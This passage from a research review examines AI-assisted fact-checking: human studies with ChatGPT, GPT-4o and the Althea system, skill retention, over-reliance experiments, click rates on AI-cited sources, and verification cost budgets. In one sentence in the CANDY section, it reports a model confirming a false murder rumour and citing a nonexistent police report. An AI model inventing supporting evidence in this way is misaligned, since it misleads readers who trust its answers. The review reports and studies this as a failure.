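DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better on the false headlines because they were older, so its training data was more likely to cover them. They call this the "breaking news problem".

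### Readers who chose to see the fact-checks

When the fact-checks were optional, about half the participants opened an average of 36.7 out of 40, and the others opened an average of 7.5.

People who opened a fact-check were more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't. Even for headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, their belief was 29 points higher. They were also more willing to share every category of headline, by 29 to 39 points.

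The fact-checks probably didn't cause this. People chose which ones to open, and the group that saw every fact-check showed no significant rise in belief in the same headlines. Perhaps people tended to check stories they already found plausible, or those who like opening fact-checks also believe and share more news. Either way, many of them read a correct warning and still believed the headline, so an optional fact-check button seems unlikely to do much good.

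### Chinese news claims before and after the training cutoff

The human study in *CANDY* found large gains from a better model. Its 48 participants were split evenly across four education levels. At each level, three people judged claims alone, three used the search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search. Half of the 140 claims dated from before November 2023, GPT-4o's training cutoff, and half from after it. The table gives the percentage of claims each group judged correctly.

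| | Alone | Baidu | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the cutoff** | | | | |
| Elementary school | 58.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| Middle school | 65.7 | 76.3 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Undergraduate | 71.7 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Master's | 73.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| **After the cutoff** | | | | |
| Elementary school | 61.7 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| Middle school | 66.3 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
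| Undergraduate | 72.3 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| Master's | 72.7 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 86.7 |

By itself, GPT-4o was right on 78% of the earlier claims and 71% of the later ones. People who used it beat both scores at every level of education, which is complementarity. The elementary-school group beat the model by only one to three points and the master's group by seven to 12, so the people who knew more seem to have corrected more of its mistakes. (The researchers don't give a score for GPT-4o working alone with web search, so we can't make the same comparison for the last column.)

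Each group had three people, so if one person scores ten points higher, the group's result rises by more than three points. This makes the overall pattern more believable than any single figure. The researchers write that the model "consistently outperforms" web search, but in two of the eight rows people using Baidu did slightly better.

GPT-4o's advantage over Baidu also shrank on newer claims. Averaged over the four levels, people using GPT-4o led people using Baidu by 4.5 points on claims from before the cutoff and by less than one point on later ones. Giving GPT-4o web search added about two points on the older claims and nearly four on the newer ones.

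The results aren't split by whether GPT-4o was right, so they can't show how often it misled people. A separate part of the project suggests why it might. When the researchers tested a false rumour that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people over a land dispute, a model confirmed it and cited a police report that didn't exist. A reader without web access would have had little reason to doubt this answer. GPT-4o invented support less often when the researchers rephrased claims it had got wrong as questions.

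### Four weeks of conversations with an AI

In these two studies, people had the model's help while they judged. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, also tested them without it. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people in the US and UK judged headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated. Each session had three steps:

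1. People judged four items alone.
2. They discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which had Google results and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Then they judged the items again.
3. They judged new items alone.

The conversations raised accuracy by 21 points on average. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time. This was close to a best case, because the researchers had tested GPT-4o on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong.

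Accuracy on the new items at the end of the session fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, while people remained about as good at recognizing real news.

The study doesn't establish that the AI eroded people's skills. People judged these items straight after a long series of conversations, when they may have been tired or used to having the AI do the work. Their judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and those fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom could have caused some of the decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they needed such a group to tell these explanations apart.

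There is better evidence that people didn't learn much. Their unaided accuracy at the start of a session hadn't improved by week 4, yet 18 of the 67 had come to believe that the AI was teaching them. One of them complained in the first week that the AI hadn't cited its sources, and by the last week credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories.

### Althea and the ten-day test

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, took up the question with 961 people in the US and included groups that had no AI. Althea is a fact-checking system that searches the web and looks for existing fact-checks, using an open-weight model from OpenAI. The study had four conditions:

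- **Summary:** Althea gave a verdict with a short account of the evidence and its sources.
- **Exploratory:** People chose what to look into, such as the claim's source or the arguments on each side, and Althea asked for their view after each step.
- **Self-search:** People checked claims without Althea, using any websites or tools they normally would.
- **Random News:** People read unrelated news and did no checking.

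Ten days later, everyone judged claims without Althea. The Self-search group saw only new claims, while the other groups saw both new claims and claims from the first session. The table covers people who completed both sessions.

| | First session | Same claims ten days later | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
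| Self-search | 75.8% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Random News | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Althea helped a great deal at first, but most of the gain was gone after ten days. On repeated claims, people who had used it were still eight or nine points ahead of the Random News group, who had only read unrelated news. On new claims they did no better than that group, so correcting their beliefs about some claims hadn't taught them to check others.

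They were no worse either. The researchers assigned people to these three groups at random, so this is better evidence about lost skill than the decline over four weeks. But people used Althea in only one session, and frequent use might still do harm.

The Exploratory condition tested whether guiding people through the steps would teach them more than giving them a finished verdict. The four-week study gave some reason to hope so, because people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards, though this was one of many correlations the researchers examined. With Althea, guidance made no difference on new claims.

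However, the two conditions were less distinct than they sound. Churina and colleagues describe the Exploratory version as withholding the verdict, but in their example conversation it showed two assessments of the claim that Duolingo had apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. After the participant had looked at the source, Althea offered an interim decision of "Not Enough Evidence". When the participant asked for fact-checks, it showed a rating of "True" from the fact-checking site Snopes.

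### People who searched for themselves

The Self-search group did best on new claims, by about 16 points or more. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn more by checking claims unaided. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because they recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of the group returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. When the researchers removed enough of the group's top scorers to allow for the lower return rate, its average fell to between 63% and 67%, and its lead was no longer statistically significant.

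The group also barely improved, scoring 75.8% in the first session and 77.1% in the second, whereas Google DeepMind's paid raters got noticeably better with practice. The group may have been better at the task from the start.

It isn't clear whether the Self-search group worked unaided at the follow-up. Churina and colleagues write that nobody had a tool then, but also that this group practised and took the test under matching conditions, and its members could search the web in the first session. If some of them searched again, their lead would partly come from looking things up.

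### Model accuracy, task and web access

The immediate effect of the model's help varied widely across the four studies. The last column compares people who had help with people who didn't, except in the four-week study, where it compares people with help to the same people before they had it. Every figure in that column is calculated except the one for the four-week study.

| | Model's own verdicts | Web search | Change in people's accuracy |
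|---|---|---|---|
| Political headlines | 21 of 40 right, 15 unsure | No | −2 points |
| *CANDY*, after the cutoff | 71% right | No | +10 points |
| *CANDY*, before the cutoff | 78% right | No | +16 points |
| Four-week study | All right, by selection | Yes | +21 points |
| Althea | All right | Yes | +25 points |

People gained more when the model was more accurate, which is the simplest explanation for why help worked in some studies and not in others. But accuracy can't be the only explanation, because ChatGPT's correct warnings about false headlines had little effect, while GPT-4o changed most of the wrong answers it discussed. A conversation, unlike a fixed paragraph under a headline, can respond to a person's own reasons. Party loyalty may also have made political headlines harder to correct, and readers may already have doubted most of the false ones. The studies differ in all these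 ways, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The studies with the two largest gains are also the least informative about over-reliance, because the model was always right and someone who accepted every verdict without thinking would have got a perfect score. Accepting every verdict would have done harm in the headline trial, as it did when people read wrong explanations. In practice, people didn't always accept the verdicts. When Althea correctly rejected a story about the world's first humanoid pregnancy robot, only 63% of the Summary group and 72% of the Exploratory group rejected it too.

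Web search would probably have settled many of the 13 true headlines that left ChatGPT unsure in 2023. By late 2025, ChatGPT, now running GPT-5, was right on all ten claims from Althea's first session, two of which had mixed evidence. Perplexity, an AI search engine, accepted the robot story. But professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all of these claims, so a model with web search often only had to find their answer. Fact-checkers usually haven't ruled on a story that broke the same day, or on a minor detail in a long answer.

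## What it costs to verify a claim

When no professional fact-checker has ruled on a claim, someone has to find the evidence, read it and decide what it shows. This takes time, which limits how many ratings a company can afford and how many sentences a reader will check. A model can save some of that time, but accepting its answer without checking it is always quicker.

### Searching, reading and judging

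For paid raters, the cost of checking an answer is roughly

*N × r × (s + d + j) × w*

where *N* is the number of claims, *r* is the number of people who rate each one, *w* is the hourly wage, and *s*, *d* and *j* are the hours that one person spends searching, reading and judging. Different kinds of help reduce different terms. Quotations from the web mostly save searching and reading, a verdict saves judging, and routing leaves people with fewer claims.

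In the first wave of Jain and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind, unassisted people made 25.2 ratings an hour. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings, which took about 13 minutes of paid work. When the researchers repeated the evidence condition, people made only 14.8 ratings an hour and each sentence received 6.42 ratings, which took 26 minutes. The repeat covered only sentences on which the AI was less confident, so the evidence itself may not have slowed people down.

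Practised raters may have done better partly because they took more time. Unassisted people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences in the final wave, up from 75.1% in the first, but by then raters were working at about half the original speed (13.0 ratings an hour). That speed is an average over one unassisted group and three assisted ones, so we can't tell how much the unassisted group slowed down.

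Checkers can often use the same search and reading to verify several related claims. The freelancers who checked biographies against Wikipedia spent well under a minute on each fact, presumably because they could check many facts against one page.

Models can also save money by checking related claims together. The verifier in *DeepFact* takes in about 517,000 tokens (very roughly 390,000 words) to check a single claim, probably including some text more than once, and this costs $1.16. Checking ten related claims together cuts the input to 94,000 tokens per claim and the cost to $0.21, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%. Most of that loss already occurs with groups of five, which cost $0.30 per claim and reach 77.9% accuracy. These costs fit a price of about $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so input probably accounts for nearly 90% of the cost.

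### Prices and hours compared

Human checking cost $4 per biography, each containing an average of 32 facts. SAFE's reported cost was about a twentieth of that, or roughly $0.20 per biography.

| Checker | Item checked | Human time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Fact in a biography | None | about $0.006 |
| Freelancers | Fact in a biography | Under a minute | about $0.12 |
| GPT-Researcher | Sentence in a research report | None | $0.18 |
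| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | Sentence in a research report | None | $0.21 |
| SmolAgents | Sentence in a research report | None | $0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | Sentence in a research report | None | $1.16 |
| Crowdworkers, no help, 5.5 ratings | Sentence from a chatbot | 13 minutes | about $2.60 |
| Crowdworkers, evidence, 6.42 ratings | Harder sentence from a chatbot | 26 minutes | about $5.20 |
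| Medical experts | Medical claim | 6 minutes | – |
| Research specialists | Sentence in a research report | at least 25 minutes | – |

The crowdworkers' costs are based on a wage of $12 an hour, the rate Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues paid people from the same recruitment site for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022).

The items differ too much to rank directly. Checking a fact such as a birthplace takes one page, while checking a sentence in a research report may take several papers. Paying more also doesn't always produce better labels. Letting GPT-Researcher search more deeply raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without making it more accurate.

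The last two rows are the table's closest match to trained fact-checkers, though both groups were experts in a subject and not in checking. The specialists' figure comes from the more than 400 hours that outside experts and the *DeepFact* team's own annotators spent on 944 claims. On the test set, first labels took up 65.5% of expert time. If the same split held for the whole project, a first label took about 17 minutes. Re-examining a disputed claim took about nine minutes in the first audit and five in each of the next two, as the experts came to know the reports and the evidence. Re-examining a claim was therefore much faster than labeling it the first time, which is a practical argument for the audit procedure even if its accuracy gains are hard to interpret.

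### Whether checking is worth the effort

Readers aren't paid by the hour, but checking still costs them effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this effort, often without realizing it, against what they gain from being right. Over-reliance would then be a choice that changes with the circumstances and not a fixed weakness of human thinking. In a simple version of this account, people check when

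*q × L > c*

where *q* is the chance that the model is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting an error, and *c* is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the error.) At $12 an hour, a check of 2.4 minutes costs 48 cents. If the model is wrong 12.3% of the time, as Google DeepMind's AI was, the check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $3.90. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the figure is $24. People therefore have less reason to check as models improve, so a larger share of the remaining errors may go unnoticed.

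Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 crowdworkers and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, though the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate it was. In some conditions it also explained its suggestion by showing the path it had taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

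The first study compared suggestions alone with suggestions plus a path highlighted on the maze. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the path made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. People did accept fewer wrong suggestions with the path in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In these mazes, following the path took much less work than solving the maze alone.

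The other studies varied the effort and the reward:

- When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than they did with a highlighted path. The directions were no better than having no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
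- People gave up more of their pay to get an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

These results support the idea that help works by making an answer easier to verify. The written directions contained the same path as the highlighted line, so they gave people just as much reason to believe the AI, but checking them took more effort.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

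*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether they faithfully describe the model's reasoning. Explanations can help with mazes because a path is slow to find but quick to check. Some factual questions are similar. A reader can confirm Einstein's birthplace in seconds if shown the sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm.

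Other claims are harder to confirm. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the person has to say which of three exits is closest. A path to one exit doesn't settle the question, because another might be closer. The claim that the invented Tarnholt Bridge was the longest suspension bridge in the country has the same problem. The reader could confirm the length of its span from a single quotation, but would also need to know the spans of the country's other suspension bridges.

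An explanation can also fail to save the reader time. It may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or it may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A reader who notices the bad reasoning still has to work out the answer from scratch.

Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations on many kinds of task. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in only five, which were also the only five with clear complementarity. This is weaker support than it appears, because they classified the tests knowing how each had turned out, and because one of the five is Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment, in which many people may have succeeded without verifying anything.

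The maze results are also limited because every wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A false explanation of a historical claim can be fluent and consistent, and paying people to look harder helps only if they can recognize the mistake. This may be why the bonus in Google DeepMind's experiments didn't reduce over-reliance, though the payments also differed, since maze solvers earned money for every right answer, not only for reaching a target.

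Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer should always count as over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to accept the model's answer, even in the rare case when it is wrong. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to the participants who followed ChatGPT's wrong explanations in 2023, because ChatGPT was right more often than unaided people were. Counting only accepted errors therefore doesn't distinguish reasonable trust from carelessness.

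### How often people open the sources

A citation makes a claim easier to check because people don't have to search for the source, but they still have to open the page and read it. In ordinary use they rarely do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a model-written summary at the top of the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages.

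They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for the search's wording and each person's habits, but the study can't show that the summaries caused them. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources. They collected the results pages in April, so some may have changed since people saw them.

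Many searches are about things that hardly matter, and the cost-benefit account predicts that people won't check those, so a click rate of 1% doesn't mean that people were careless 99% of the time. Better evidence would come from people who had a reason to check.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from mid-2025 versions of nine chatbots. The researchers didn't mention the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them. Students used ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. With an average of 9.5 references per answer, a 12% click rate would still mean about one click per answer. But students often agreed with an answer without looking at any source, and they mostly rated their satisfaction above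 4 out of 5.

Workplace users may check sources more often. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports a survey about a human resources tool in which 48% of respondents said they sometimes or often clicked the sources in AI answers, and 52% said they rarely or never did. People may overstate how often they check, and "sometimes" could mean once a month.

Small obstacles seem to reduce how much people explore an AI's sources. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources to people who were writing with an AI's help. Those who had to expand a collapsed list spent 19.2% of their interactions on continuous exploration of the sources, compared with 32.4% for those with a sidebar. In Warren and colleagues' paid experiment, people also had to click to see the evidence, and most opened all of it, but checking was their task.

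### A budget for 100 claims

Suppose a company wants to check a report with 100 claims. It could use AI alone, people alone, or AI with the least certain 15% of claims sent to people. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- The claims are about as hard as the sentences in Google DeepMind's experiments, and the AI and the people make errors at the same rates as they did there.
- The AI checks each claim 50 times, as Google DeepMind's did, to produce a majority verdict and a confidence score. Each run costs as much as checking one fact with SAFE did in 2024, about $0.0062.
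- People earn $12 an hour. Their speed and the number of ratings per claim come from the wave that supplied the accuracy figure.
- Splitting the report into claims, training the raters and paying the recruitment site cost nothing, and the company uses every rating it pays for.

| Scheme | AI cost | Human hours | Human cost | Total | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | $31 | 0 | $0 | $31 | 12.3 |
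| People only, new raters | $0 | 21.8 | $262 | $262 | 19.4 |
| Routing, new raters without help | $31 | 3.3 | $39 | $70 | 10.7 |
| Routing, practised raters without help | $31 | 4.2 | $50 | $81 | 9.7 |
| Routing, raters with evidence | $31 | 6.5 | $78 | $109 | 8.7 |

Using new raters alone costs the most and leaves the most errors. Routing costs $39 to $78 more than AI alone and leaves 1.6 to 3.6 fewer errors, or about $19 to $25 per error removed. By the rule above, paying for people is worthwhile if a wrong label would cost the company more than that.

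The lower human cost for new raters is probably too low, because it assumes their average speed over easy and hard sentences. If the hardest 15 slowed them to 14.2 ratings an hour, the average across the second wave, their cost would rise from $39 to $70, or about $44 per error removed. Practised raters working without help look like good value, but the company would first have to pay for their practice. A higher wage would raise all the human costs in proportion, so at $25 an hour they would roughly double.

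The price of the AI matters even more. If each of the 50 runs cost $1.16, as with DeepFact-Eval, the AI would cost $5,800, about 22 times the cost of using people alone. Nearly all of that would go toward measuring the AI's confidence and taking a majority vote. Using five runs would reduce the AI's cost to $580, but five votes between two labels can produce only three levels of confidence (60%, 80% and 100%), so the company would choose the 15 claims much less precisely.

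If the text were a deep research report, checking it would require specialists who charge more than $12 an hour. At 17 minutes per claim and an assumed $50 an hour, they would need 28 hours and cost about $1,400 to label all 100 claims once. A single run of DeepFact-Eval would cost $116 if it checked claims one at a time, or $21 if it checked them in groups of ten. Grouping would lead to about seven more mistakes, so checking claims one at a time costs roughly $13 for each mistake it avoids. Sending 15 claims to a specialist would add about four hours and $210, which would be worthwhile only if the verifier's mistakes were concentrated among those 15.
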